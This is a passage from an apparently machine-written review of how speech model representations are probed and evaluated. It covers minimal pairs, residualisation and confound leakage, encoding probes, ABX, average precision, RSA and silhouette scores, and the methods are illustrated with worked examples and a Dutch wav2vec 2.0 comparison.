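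Minimal pairs apply the same idea to whole sentences. Each pair has an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence that differ in a single word or ending, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 116,300 such pairs, converted to synthetic speech. Of its 71 tasks, 67 test grammar and 4 test knowledge of concepts, as in "A kettle is used for boiling" and "A hammer is used for boiling". A linear probe labelled each sentence as acceptable or not from its average vector. The self-supervised models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, exceeded 90% on syntax, reached 80–90% on word endings and got about 60% on concepts, where chance is 50%.

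The single synthetic voice removes differences between speakers, and the two sentences in a pair have nearly the same words and length. They must still differ in the critical word, which may be enough for a probe to tell them apart within a task. In the paper's example for one syntactic task, the acceptable sentence is "Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve", and the unacceptable one has "who" instead of "that". If the rest of the task follows this template, a probe only has to detect "who". The concept tasks are less open to this shortcut, because a kettle, for example, is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. This difference between the tasks could explain part of the gap between grammar and concepts, which He and colleagues interpret as speech models encoding form better than meaning.

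Their untrained networks fit this worry. Many scored above chance on the syntactic tasks and near chance on the concept tasks. To correct for it, He and colleagues calculate a selection score,

trained accuracy × (1 + (0.5 − untrained accuracy) / 0.5)

so that 90% on the trained network and 60% on the untrained one gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But training makes words easier to recognise, so a probe that detects "who" also gains from training, and this gain remains in the score.

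They also replaced every sentence's vector with random numbers, and accuracy fell to chance. Random numbers contain no acoustic cues, so accuracy would have fallen even if the original scores came from leftover acoustic cues. The drop therefore can't confirm, as they say it does, that the scores had another source. Testing each probe on critical words absent from its training data would be more informative, as would training it on one syntactic task and testing it on another.

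### Subtracting the confound from the vectors

Residualisation removes the confound from the vectors without changing the recordings. Huo and Dunbar used it in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* to test whether HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 represent words or only the phonemes that make them up. An ordinary word probe can't answer this, because a layer that represents the three phonemes of "cat" in order already contains almost all the information needed to identify the word.

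They labelled every frame with its phoneme and fitted a ridge regression that predicts the frame's vector from this label alone. The prediction is roughly the average vector of all frames with that phoneme. They subtracted it,

residual = h − predicted vector for the frame's phoneme

and trained a linear probe to pick the frame's word from 8,217 possibilities using only the residual. They then repeated the procedure with pairs of phonemes and with triphones, which are a phoneme together with its neighbours on both sides. A triphone can be a whole word, in which case subtracting its average would remove the word along with its sounds. They therefore left such cases out when fitting the regression.

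Before any subtraction, word accuracy peaked at somewhat over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting single phonemes did not change this pattern. Subtracting triphones reduced accuracy substantially in the other layers. In these four, it made words of three to six phonemes much harder to identify, but accuracy stayed well above two baselines. The first baseline, always guessing the most common word of the right length, is correct 14.9% of the time for three-phoneme words and at most 0.4% for words of four to six. The second and more important baseline, guessing the most common word for the current triphone, is correct 50.3% of the time, which means that three phonemes alone are enough to guess the word in half the cases.

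Huo and Dunbar interpret the result as evidence that the layers encode words partly independently of local sounds. The word "local" matters because a layer that encoded five or six phonemes in order would also identify most words after the triphone was removed. They accept that the models may draw on longer context without representing each word as such. They also don't specify whether frames from one spoken word could fall into both the training and test folds. If they could, the probe might gain some accuracy by recognising the recording.

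### When subtraction adds the confound back

Residualisation should always come with a test of whether the confound is gone. Huo and Dunbar tested this by training a linear probe to predict phonemes from the residuals. The table gives the probe's accuracy in selected layers. The most common phoneme covers 11.6% of frames, so complete removal should bring accuracy down to about 0.12. "Standardised" means they first rescaled each dimension of the vector to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the main experiment.

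| Model and layer | Before subtraction | After, standardised | After, not standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, last convolutional | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| HuBERT, layer 12 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last convolutional | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 7 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 11 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Without standardisation, the subtraction meant to remove the phonemes let a probe identify them perfectly in the convolutional layer of both models. With standardisation, accuracy in HuBERT's convolutional layer still rose from 0.46 to 0.78. This can happen because the subtraction uses the correct labels, taking one vector from every "s" frame and another from every "a" frame. Unless it exactly cancels the phoneme information already there, it adds information about each frame's label.

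Huo and Dunbar suggest that the probe uses differences in how the unstandardised vectors are distributed for different phonemes, but this can't fully explain the results of a linear probe. The probe's loss is a convex function of its scores, so its average loss on a phoneme's frames is never lower than its loss on their average vector. If all phonemes had the same average vector, the best linear probe would predict from phoneme frequencies alone. The averages must therefore still have differed. One likely cause is the ridge penalty, which pulls the estimates away from the true averages. Another is the exclusion of phonemes that are whole words, such as "a". When Huo and Dunbar included these phonemes, phoneme accuracy in layers 1–10 fell below 0.16.

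After single phonemes were subtracted, the phoneme probe still had an accuracy of 0.27–0.28 in the layers that matter most for the paper's conclusion. The paper argues that the word probe relies on something other than this remaining phoneme information, because word accuracy varies a lot between the middle layers while the remaining phoneme accuracy hardly does. This argument is reasonable, but the claim about words depends on subtracting triphones, and the published check covers only the subtraction of single phonemes.

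A probe with hidden layers would make the problem worse, because it can tell two sounds apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose a feature is 0 in 90% of each sound's frames, and in the other 10% it is 3 for "s" and 1 for "a". The averages are then 0.3 and 0.1. If both sounds are equally common, a classifier using this feature can be right at most 55% of the time. Subtracting each sound's average changes the values to −0.3 or 2.7 for "s" and −0.1 or 0.9 for "a". Both averages are now 0, but each of the four values belongs to only one sound, so a nonlinear classifier can be right every time.

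Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this happens with real data. In ten standard datasets, they treated the target itself as the confound, which is the most extreme case possible, and subtracted from the features everything it could predict linearly. Prediction improved in seven of the ten datasets for networks with one hidden layer and in eight for decision trees, although the subtraction should have made it impossible.

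In a clinical example, Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features from 126 people to predict who had ADHD. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked a patient above a healthy person 71% of the time. After they corrected for age, sex, education and depression scores, this rose to 86%, which would look like a successful correction. Correcting for depression alone gave 91%. They then shuffled the features, so that these were no longer related to the people, and corrected for depression again. The forest still reached 84%, so the correction itself must have been adding information about depression, which correlates with ADHD.

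They recommend comparing performance before and after removing the confound, investigating any increase, and repeating the removal on shuffled features. They know of no procedure that can definitely exclude leakage. For probing, the safest course is to use a linear probe on the residuals and report how well it still predicts the confound.

### Predicting the vectors from the features

All these methods predict a label from vectors. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), Shen and colleagues instead predicted the vectors from a set of known features, a method they call an encoding probe. Neuroscientists have long predicted brain activity from features in the same way.

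One reason for the reversal is that scores for different labels aren't comparable. In wav2vec 2.0, the speaker probe reached 94.5% at its best layer (layer 12), and a phone probe reached 70.3% at its best layer (layer 9). This doesn't mean that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the two tasks have different numbers of categories and the scores come from different layers. At layer 9, speaker accuracy is only 63.6%.

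The encoding probe puts all features on one scale. It is a ridge regression whose inputs describe a frame's acoustics, phone probabilities, speaker, word and grammatical role, and whose output is the frame's vector. Its error measure is the unexplained variance,

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

Shen and colleagues then fit the regression again without one group of features and record how much UV rises. If UV is 0.50 with all the features, 0.52 without the speaker features and 0.58 without the phone features, then the speaker features explain 0.02 that no other features can, and the phone features explain 0.08. When two groups overlap, removing either one has little effect because the other carries much of the same information, so they also remove groups together.

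At every layer of the original wav2vec 2.0 and of a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, removing either the acoustics or the phones raised UV more than removing the speaker did. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, however, UV was very low with all features and close to 1 without the speaker, so these layers vary almost entirely with who is talking. An ordinary probe could still read phones from these layers better than the majority baseline, even though phones accounted for little of the variation.

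Shen and colleagues also returned to the question of *Wave to Syntax*. Removing the word features raised UV more than removing the grammatical ones, but removing either set raised it, in speech models and in BERT. They conclude that grammar is not just a by-product of the words. Their choice of features weakens the evidence for this. The grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, which a model could track without any grammar. The word features are 100-number vectors, and a linear classifier given these vectors gets the part of speech right only 62.8% of the time. A part-of-speech label may therefore supply information about the word that the regression couldn't extract from its vector.

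A feature group's size also affects its apparent contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic group, the words kept only about 57% of their contribution, and at 10 numbers they kept about 29%. The researchers therefore advise caution in ranking different features and put more trust in comparisons of the same feature between models. Group size probably doesn't explain the low ranking of speaker identity, because the speaker group is larger than the acoustic group, which ranks above it. The most common speaker accounts for about 0.4% of the frames, so there must be around 250 speakers, each with a separate input.

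Removing a group also shrinks the regression, which could raise UV by itself. Shuffling the group's values between frames instead keeps the size the same, and gave nearly identical results. The remaining limits are harder to test. The regression is linear, the recordings are all read audiobooks, and the method controls only for features the researchers thought to include.

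## How do zero-shot measures work, and what do they assume?

Almost every method so far fits a probe, a regression or a confound correction to the labels. Zero-shot measures skip this fitting and use the distances or probabilities that a model already provides.

For the measures in this section, "zero-shot" means that the researcher fits nothing to the labels, and no prompt is involved. The term more commonly means that a model performs a task it was not trained on. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, for example, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) gave models such as Whisper a recording with a written instruction and took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

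The researcher still needs labels to build a zero-shot test, because they have to know which recordings contain which phones. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* that their four zero-shot metrics rely on expert labels, although these metrics train no classifier. Without a classifier, memorisation by a probe can't explain a score, but the researcher has to assume that the model's ordinary distances or probabilities reflect the information being tested.

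### ABX

The ABX test comes from experiments on human perception. Suppose one speaker has recorded "bag" three times and "beg" four times. Take one "bag" as A, another "bag" as X and a "beg" as B. The test succeeds if X is closer to A than to B, and a tie counts as half a success. These recordings give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 such triples. With n_A recordings of the first word and n_B of the second, the error rate is

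error = (triples where B is closer to X + half the ties) / (n_A × (n_A − 1) × n_B)

The researcher then swaps the words, so that X is a "beg" (4 × 3 × 3 = 36 triples), and averages the two error rates. Distances unrelated to the words give an error of 50%.

Two recordings seldom have the same number of frames, so dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches one sequence of frames to fit the other. It fills in a table with an entry for each pair of frames, one from each recording. Each entry is the distance between the two frames plus the smallest of three earlier entries: one frame back in the first recording, one frame back in the second, or one frame back in both. The last entry is the total distance along the best alignment. Nguyen and colleagues use the angle between two frames' vectors as the distance and average it along the best alignment.

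Instead of aligning frames with dynamic time warping (DTW), one can average the frames of each recording and compare the averages. Suppose each frame is a single number. The sequences (0, 4) and (0, 0, 4) could be the same sound at two speeds, and their DTW distance is 0, although their averages are 2 and 1.33. The sequences (0, 4) and (4, 0) have the same average but a DTW distance of 8. DTW therefore preserves order and largely removes duration, which is a drawback when duration is part of the contrast, as with long and short vowels.

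Small errors in this procedure are easy to miss. In their paper on *fastabx*, a program for ABX tests, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025) found that an earlier program, used in the 2021 Zero Resource challenge, had cut off the last frame of every unit. The loss is small for a long unit in 20 ms frames, but an 80 ms phone in 40 ms frames would lose half its data.

Poli and colleagues specify any ABX test by three conditions. "ON" names the attribute that A and X share and B lacks, "BY" names one that all three share, and "ACROSS" names one that A and B share but X does not. The standard phone test is ON phoneme and BY context, meaning the neighbouring phones are the same. The within-speaker version is also BY speaker, while the across-speaker version is ACROSS speaker. Scores are averaged over contexts, then speakers, then pairs of phonemes, which keeps the most frequent combinations from dominating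 the result.

The same program can test ON speaker, BY phoneme and BY context. Poli and colleagues ran this test on HuBERT before and after Spin, further training meant to remove differences between speakers. Spin raised the error on speakers, as intended. A high ABX error is therefore not a fault in itself, and no single ABX score measures the general quality of a representation.

### How the speakers in a triple change the result

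An invented example shows how much ABX depends on the choice of triples. Each vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one phone and −1 for another, and the second depends only on the speaker. Take

X = (1, 0), A = (1, 5), B = (−1, 1)

Suppose the first coordinate of a representation encodes the phone and the second encodes the speaker. X and A are the same phone but differ by 5 in the speaker coordinate, while X and B differ by 2 in the phone coordinate and 1 in the speaker coordinate. The Euclidean distance from X is 5 to A and √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 to B, so ABX wrongly matches X with B. A linear probe that reads only the first coordinate would classify every phone correctly.

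If A and B instead come from the same speaker, B = (−1, 5). B is then √(2² + 5²) = 5.39 from X, while A is 5 away, so ABX succeeds. The speaker difference adds 25 to both squared distances, so only the phone difference determines which is closer. This is why the across-speaker version takes A and B from one person.

But the margin of 0.39 is small. People never say a word the same way twice, and if that variation changed A's second coordinate from 5 to 5.4, the test would fail again. When all three recordings come from one speaker, the distances are about 0 and 2, which leaves much more room for such variation.

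MFCCs, which are plain sound features, show the same effect. On clean audiobook recordings, Nguyen and colleagues measured an ABX error for MFCCs of 10.95% within speakers and 20.94% across speakers. The errors were 3.41% and 4.18% for a large model trained with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a self-supervised method that predicts upcoming frames. Testing only within speakers would have missed most of the model's advantage over MFCCs.

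MFCCs involve no learning, yet they got 89% of the within-speaker triples right. Untrained networks can also score above 50%, because they compute their vectors from the sound, and similar sounds tend to get similar vectors. 50% is only the score that unrelated distances would give, so a claim about training needs the same acoustic and untrained baselines as a probe does.

In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots and colleagues took A, B and X from different speakers and contexts and averaged the frames in each phone. B's speaker can therefore sound more like X's speaker than A's speaker does, as in the first version of the example. This makes the test stricter than the usual across-speaker one, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable.

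The outcome also depends on the type of distance. The first triple succeeds when distance is measured by angle, because A is 79° from X and B is 135° from it. But angles depend on where the origin is. Adding 10 to every first coordinate leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged but reduces the angles to 24° for A and 6° for B, so the triple now fails by angle too. Real vectors often have a large average in some dimensions, and subtracting that average before measuring angles can change an ABX score even if the model stays the same.

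### Controlling the context

The standard ABX test compares "bag" with "beg" and uses another "bag" as X, so the neighbouring phones are always the same. A model could pass it even if its vectors for the vowels in "bag" and "cat" had nothing in common. Such a model would have a separate vowel category for each context and nothing like a phoneme, which is the same unit in every context.

*Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations* (Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2022) tested for this by dropping the requirement that the contexts match. X can then be the vowel in "cat", while A is the vowel in "bag" and B the vowel in "beg". Hallap and colleagues point out that neighbouring phones can greatly change how people pronounce a sound. A model with a low error on the standard test may therefore still do badly on this one.

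For other properties, the context is a cue that the test has to remove. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) tested stress, pitch accent and tone with words that have the same phones. In English, A might be the noun "permit" and B the verb "permit", both from one speaker, with the noun from another speaker as X. The English recordings came from sentences such as "A permit is required for long stays" and "Some hotels permit smoking". A Transformer's vector for "permit" also contains information about the words around it, so A and X could be close just because both follow an article. Sun and colleagues therefore cut each word out of its sentence before giving it to the model.

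They tested 17 self-supervised models and native listeners. The table gives error rates for the natural recordings, using each model's best layer.

| Contrast | Word pairs | Native listeners | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English stress | 15 | 29% | 26% for the worst |
| Japanese pitch accent | 23 | 9% | 19% for the best |
| Mandarin tone | 2,310 | 2% | 5% for the best |

All the models did much better than spectrograms and MFCCs. The comparison with people slightly favours the models, because Sun and colleagues used the same triples to pick the best layer and to report the results. The English result is also not purely about stress, because in four of the 15 pairs the unstressed vowel becomes weaker, as in "conduct", and a model can tell such words apart by the vowel alone. Both people and models did best on pairs of this kind.

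Cutting out the words also made the task harder. For Japanese, Sun and colleagues had recordings of both words of a pair in identical sentences, so the models could process the whole sentence without the context revealing the answer. This reduced the error at the best layers by a median of 9.4 points. They suggest that deeper layers use the surrounding speech, which would fit their finding that the gap grew with depth. Some of the gap may also arise because the models were trained on longer recordings, which are unlike isolated words. The ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.91), so the cut-out words were still good enough for comparing models.

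The method needs few examples, but sorting them into A and B is itself a form of labelling, although the paper describes the method as needing no explicit labels. Native speakers also checked the stress of every English target word and reviewed every Japanese sample. Synthetic speech could reduce this work, but results so far are mixed. For Japanese and Mandarin, the scores across layers on synthetic and natural speech had a median correlation of 0.93. For English, it was 0.50 with one speech synthesiser and 0.85 with another.

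### Same-different average precision

ABX only compares distances to the same X, whereas the same-different task ranks all pairs of recordings on one scale. Researchers use the same-different task mainly for acoustic word embeddings, which represent each spoken word as a single vector. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) credits the task to Carlin and colleagues, who published it in 2011.

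N recorded words form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The researcher computes the distance for each pair and accepts the pair as the same word if the distance is below a threshold. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are the same word, and recall is the share of all same-word pairs that are accepted. Raising the threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision.

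Two recordings of "cat" and two of "dog" form six pairs, two of which match. If the matching pairs are the closest and third closest, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83.

The chance level for average precision is roughly the share of pairs that match, which is tiny in large datasets. In *Unsupervised neural and Bayesian models for zero-resource speech processing* (2017), about 96,000 of 60.7 million pairs were the same word, so random distances would score about 0.16%. An average precision of 20% can therefore be a good result, while an ABX accuracy of 20% would be far worse than guessing.

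A model that groups recordings by voice can easily match two recordings of a word when the same person says both. *Improved acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages using multilingual transfer* (2020) therefore computes recall only over pairs from different speakers.

Some embeddings are trained on matching word pairs, so they may have memorised the test words even though the measure itself involves no training. *Improving Acoustic Word Embeddings through Correspondence Training of Self-supervised Speech Representations* (2024) therefore adds a second test set containing only words that never occurred in training. For English, this restriction reduced the number of pairs from 5.1 million to 1.4 million.

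ABX and average precision can rank embeddings very differently. Algayres, Zaiem and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the reliability of acoustic speech embeddings*, computed both for 17 kinds of embedding in five datasets. On one of the English datasets, they compared a recurrent network that had learned to compress and rebuild spectral features with an embedding made of smoothed samples of the sound, taken at regular intervals. The network did much better on ABX, with an error of 3.1% against 7.9% for the samples, but much worse on average precision, with 4.7% against 11.2%.

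ABX and average precision can disagree without either being wrong, because average precision assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in the space and ABX does not. Suppose recordings of "bit" are 1 apart and lie 2 from "bat", while recordings of "elephant" are 3 apart and lie 6 from "elegant". Every ABX triple built from these pairs succeeds. But a threshold high enough to accept two recordings of "elephant" as the same word also accepts "bit" and "bat", which lowers average precision.

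The two measures also rank the datasets differently. For the smoothed samples, average precision was better on Xitsonga than on English (45.7% against 11.2%), but ABX error was worse (12.5% against 7.9%). A different share of matching pairs in each corpus could cause this, so average precision is hard to compare between corpora.

Algayres and colleagues also used the embeddings for a practical task, estimating how often a stretch of speech occurs in a corpus. When they excluded an embedding built from the correct transcription, any two of the three scores shared only 33–53% of their variance. They conclude that no single measure yet captures an embedding's quality for every purpose. An early study by Carlin and colleagues had found a perfect correlation between average precision and phone error rate, but only for supervised systems.

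### RSA and silhouette scores

ABX and average precision require only information about which recordings match. RSA correlates graded similarities in two spaces, so it can test whether a model's space resembles a whole system of relations, such as similarity in meaning.

Take three words and invented distances:

| Pair | Speech model | Reference for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.6 | 0.3 |
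| cat, car | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| dog, car | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.33. The speech model places "cat" next to "car" because they sound alike, and the reference places it next to "dog". The model may still contain information about meaning, but the correlation reflects every difference between the words, and differences in sound dominate.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran this analysis on 889 recordings of 297 Dutch words, with vectors from the text model fastText as the reference. They left out pairs of recordings of the same word, which have the same fastText vector and so a reference distance of zero. Including these pairs would have raised the score of a model that recognised the words but had no information about how they relate. Each recording occurs in 888 of the 394,716 possible pairs, so an ordinary significance test, which treats all pairs as independent,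 would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Silhouette scores measure how tightly the recordings of a category cluster. For each recording, let a be its average distance to the others in its category and b its average distance to the nearest other category. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 3, the score is 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are positive when a recording is closer to its own category than to any other. With many categories, random labels give a slightly negative average instead of zero, because b is the smallest of many similar numbers.

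In the Dutch study, the researchers first reduced the vectors to 36 dimensions for 37 phones and 49 dimensions for 50 words, once with principal component analysis (PCA) and once with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). PCA keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, without using the labels. LDA uses the labels to find directions that separate the categories, and it can find at most one fewer direction than there are categories. A silhouette score computed after PCA is therefore a zero-shot measure, while the same score computed after LDA is an optimised one. The researchers fitted PCA and LDA on one set of speakers and computed the scores on others.

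PCA is also fitted to the data, though not to the labels, and it assumes that the categories differ along the directions of greatest variation. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the speaker coordinate is 0 or 5 and the phone coordinate is −1 or 1, with all combinations equally common. Using PCA to reduce the data to one dimension would keep the speaker coordinate and discard the phone coordinate. LDA fitted to the phone labels would do the reverse.

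### Probabilities instead of distances

Distances don't help much in testing whether a sentence is grammatical, because there is no natural second sentence that it should be close to. Nguyen and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two recordings.

In the spot-the-word test, each pair of recordings contains a real word and an invented one, such as "brick" and "blick". The model passes if it gives the real word the higher probability. In the acceptability test, each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". A speech synthesiser produced the recordings for both tests. Random guessing would score 50% on each test.

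Models such as HuBERT don't supply a probability for a whole recording, so Nguyen and colleagues built a system in stages. A CPC model turns the sound into vectors, a clustering program replaces each vector with one of 50 unit numbers, and a language model learns to predict the resulting sequences. One of the language models is a version of BERT, which predicts hidden units from those on both sides. To score a recording, the researchers hide 15 units, record the probability that BERT gives to the correct ones, move five units along and repeat, then multiply the results:

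score = P(first hidden span | the rest) × P(second hidden span | the rest) × …

The spans overlap, so the score counts most units about three times. It is therefore not a true probability, and Nguyen and colleagues call it a pseudo-probability. Each extra span also multiplies the score by a number below 1, so a longer recording tends to score lower regardless of its grammar.

A system could pass these tests by preferring common sounds. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues chose the pairs so that the frequencies of single phones and of two-phone sequences would favour the right answer about half the time. For spot-the-word, they first balanced the whole set, but the phone frequencies still tended to favour frequent and short words. They then balanced each group of words of similar length and frequency separately.

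N-gram baselines show how well this worked for the acceptability test. The phone unigram model scores a sentence by how common its phones are, and the bigram model by how common each phone is after the previous one. The table gives accuracy on the 6,300 development pairs.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phone unigrams | 48.29% |
| Phone bigrams | 50.20% |
| Word bigrams | 51.64% |
| Word unigrams | 54.40% |
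| Best speech system | 56.14% |
| BERT trained on phone transcriptions | 66.78% |
| RoBERTa, trained on far more text | 81.56% |

(People scored 88.60% on the original written version of the test.)

The phone baselines score close to 50%, so phone frequencies can't explain the speech system's score. Word frequencies are a more plausible explanation, because the word-unigram baseline uses no grammar and comes within two points of the speech system. The system also recognises many words, scoring 75.56% on spot-the-word. It beat word unigrams in nine of 12 groups of grammatical constructions, so it may have learned a little more than which words are common, but the evidence that it learned grammar is weak.

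A low score is also hard to attribute to one component, because it depends on every component in the chain. On spot-the-word, BERT reached 92.19% when it was trained on phones aligned to the recordings instead of automatic units. Clustering had raised the within-speaker ABX error from 3.41% to 6.38%, so the units, rather than the language model, probably account for part of the lower score with automatic units.

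### Choices that affect the score

A zero-shot measure has no weights to train, but the researcher still chooses the layer, the distance, the way of pooling frames, the context and the triples or pairs. Even the selection of contrasts matters. An ABX test limited to similar vowels will give a higher error than one that also includes "s" against "a". Nguyen and colleagues report how several other choices changed their results:

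| Choice | Measure | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the large CPC model | Within-speaker ABX error | 9.62% (layer 1) | 3.41% (layer 2) |
| Number of clusters | Within-speaker ABX error | 17.0% (2,000 clusters) | 10.3% (50 clusters) |
| Units hidden at a time, and step size | Spot-the-word accuracy | 59.14% (5 and 5) | 72.52% (15 and 1) |
| Pooling in BERT's layer 4 | Word similarity | 1.47 (average) | 6.25 (maximum) |

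The last row comes from a fourth test, which correlates the distances between spoken words with people's judgements of how similar the words are in meaning. The correlation is multiplied by 100. For each system, Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and pooling method that scored best on the development set, then reported results on a separate test set. This is sound practice, but the choice uses labels, so the measure is no longer strictly zero-shot.

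Selecting the best of 39 combinations of layer and pooling could also easily produce a score of 6.25 by chance. With 705 independent word pairs, correlations between unrelated lists would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 on this scale. On the test set, the same system scored 5.17 for synthetic speech and 1.75 for natural speech.

Scores also depend on how the test data are weighted. Alishahi, Chrupała and colleagues (2021), in *ZR-2021VG*, used the same four tests for systems that had also learned from images with spoken captions. On natural speech, the larger of these systems scored −0.10 for word similarity when each of the 12 sets of human judgements counted equally, and 10.96 when the sets counted in proportion to their size. The smallest sets gave unstable results, and equal weighting let these offset the results from the larger sets.

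A representation can contain information even when its zero-shot score is close to chance. Nguyen and colleagues ran the within-speaker ABX test on every layer of their best BERT model. The error was 11.82% at the input layer, rose to 47.40% at layer 4, and fell to 3.30% at layer 12. The information that distinguishes the phones at layer 12 must have passed through layer 4, but the angles between vectors there barely reflect it.

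## Do trained probes and zero-shot measures give the same answer?

Trained probes and zero-shot measures often agree on large differences between models, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about smaller ones, even on the same vectors. The clearest comparison comes from a study that tested whether training a model on Dutch helps it represent Dutch.

### Four models and the phones of Dutch

Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of a model's training language. One compared distances and found little effect on how well models separate phoneme contrasts, while others trained classifiers and found an advantage for properties such as tone. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* notes that the difference in methods could have caused this disagreement, so it applies both methods to the same models.

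They compared four wav2vec 2.0 models with the same architecture. They trained one themselves on 831 hours of Dutch. The other three were trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages (4,500 hours of them Dutch), and 600 hours of non-speech sound. The test recordings were Dutch audiobooks and face-to-face conversations.

| Measure for phones | Fitted to phone labels? | Advantage of the Dutch model |
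|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | Yes | Clear |
| Silhouette score after LDA | Yes | Clear |
| Silhouette score after PCA | No | Less clear |
| ABX accuracy | No | Less clear |

The weaker ABX result is unlikely to be due to too few triples. The researchers used over 222,000 triples from the audiobooks (about 3,700 for each of 59 contrasts) and over 66,000 from the conversations.

However, the probe and the ABX test differ in more than their use of labels for training. The probe has to tell apart all 666 pairs of the 37 phones (37 × 36 / 2), while the ABX test covers only 59 of these pairs. The comparison between LDA and PCA is cleaner, because the two silhouette scores differ only in whether the phone labels help to choose the 36 dimensions. This difference alone changed how clearly the Dutch advantage showed.

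### Why a small subspace matters

The researchers suggest that the information specific to Dutch phones occupies only a few of the many directions in which the vectors vary. Such information is easy to decode even though it is not prominent.

This can greatly affect a comparison between models. Suppose again that two vowels differ in only one of 768 numbers, by 2 in an English model and by 4 in a Dutch one, and that every number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe labels 84% of the vowels correctly in the English model and 98% in the Dutch model. ABX accuracy with Euclidean distance is only about 52% and 57%, because X's squared distance to B exceeds its squared distance to A by an average of only 4 in the English model and 16 in the Dutch one, with a standard deviation of about 96.

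The study did not measure the size of the subspace, but LDA still showed a clear advantage after keeping only 36 of 768 dimensions, so less than 5% of the dimensions are enough to contain it. The researchers warn that ABX may therefore be a less sensitive test of language-specific information, especially in models with long vectors. A large multilingual model could keep a small subspace for each language, and a probe might then do as well on each language as it would with a model trained on that language alone.

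For words, the two kinds of measure agreed. The researchers took 50 common words, each spoken by up to nine people, and found the Dutch advantage with both PCA and LDA. RSA against the text model fastText also showed this advantage. LDA greatly improved the silhouette scores for phones, but word scores were about the same with PCA and LDA. The researchers suggest that word identity is prominent across the whole space, so LDA can improve little on PCA.

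Another possible reason is that LDA had too little training data. It was fitted on only about 300 word recordings, and in 768 dimensions it can separate them along directions that are useless for new speakers. If so, the similar scores are weaker evidence that words are prominent. This would not explain the Dutch advantage under PCA and RSA, which don't use word labels for fitting.

### Word error rates after fine-tuning

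The researchers also fine-tuned all four models to transcribe Dutch, using 78 hours of read speech from the Spoken Dutch Corpus. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Model | Same corpus | Audiobooks | Short read sentences | Conversations | News and telephone speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| Multilingual | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 78.8 | 37.2 |
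| English | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| Non-speech | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 94.9 | 75.7 |

The Dutch model had an advantage besides its language, because the Spoken Dutch Corpus also supplied 537 of its 831 hours of pre-training. The audiobooks and short sentences come from collections used in its pre-training too. But the model also made 32% fewer errors than the multilingual model on news and telephone speech, which come from a separate benchmark.

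These results fit the clear advantage that the probes measured, but they don't show that the probes were right and ABX was wrong. Fine-tuning uses transcripts to change the model's weights, so it can use information that barely affects the distances ABX compares in the original model. Four models are also too few to test which measure predicts error rates best. The researchers caution that models can rank very differently when frozen and when fine-tuned.

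De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) studied how structure emerges during training. They preferred measures of the representation space's structure to classification accuracy, which earlier work had found less sensitive to small changes between checkpoints. They used LDA silhouettes for phones, syllables, word forms and parts of speech, RSA for acoustics and meaning, and ABX for homophones (words that sound the same but differ in meaning). Of these measures, only LDA silhouettes involve fitting to labels. In some models, meaning and homophones approached their final scores before word forms did. This order might partly reflect the different measures, not only what the models learned first.

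### Four measures of discrete codes

Researchers had already found such disagreements in models that turn speech into discrete codes. One layer in these models replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) tested how well such codes match phonemes in two models, one trained to reconstruct the waveform and the other to match photographs with spoken captions. They varied the codebook from 32 to 1,024 entries and also ran every test on untrained copies of the models.

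They compared a linear classifier, RSA, ABX and normalised mutual information (NMI), which for codes X and phoneme labels Y is

NMI = 2 × I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

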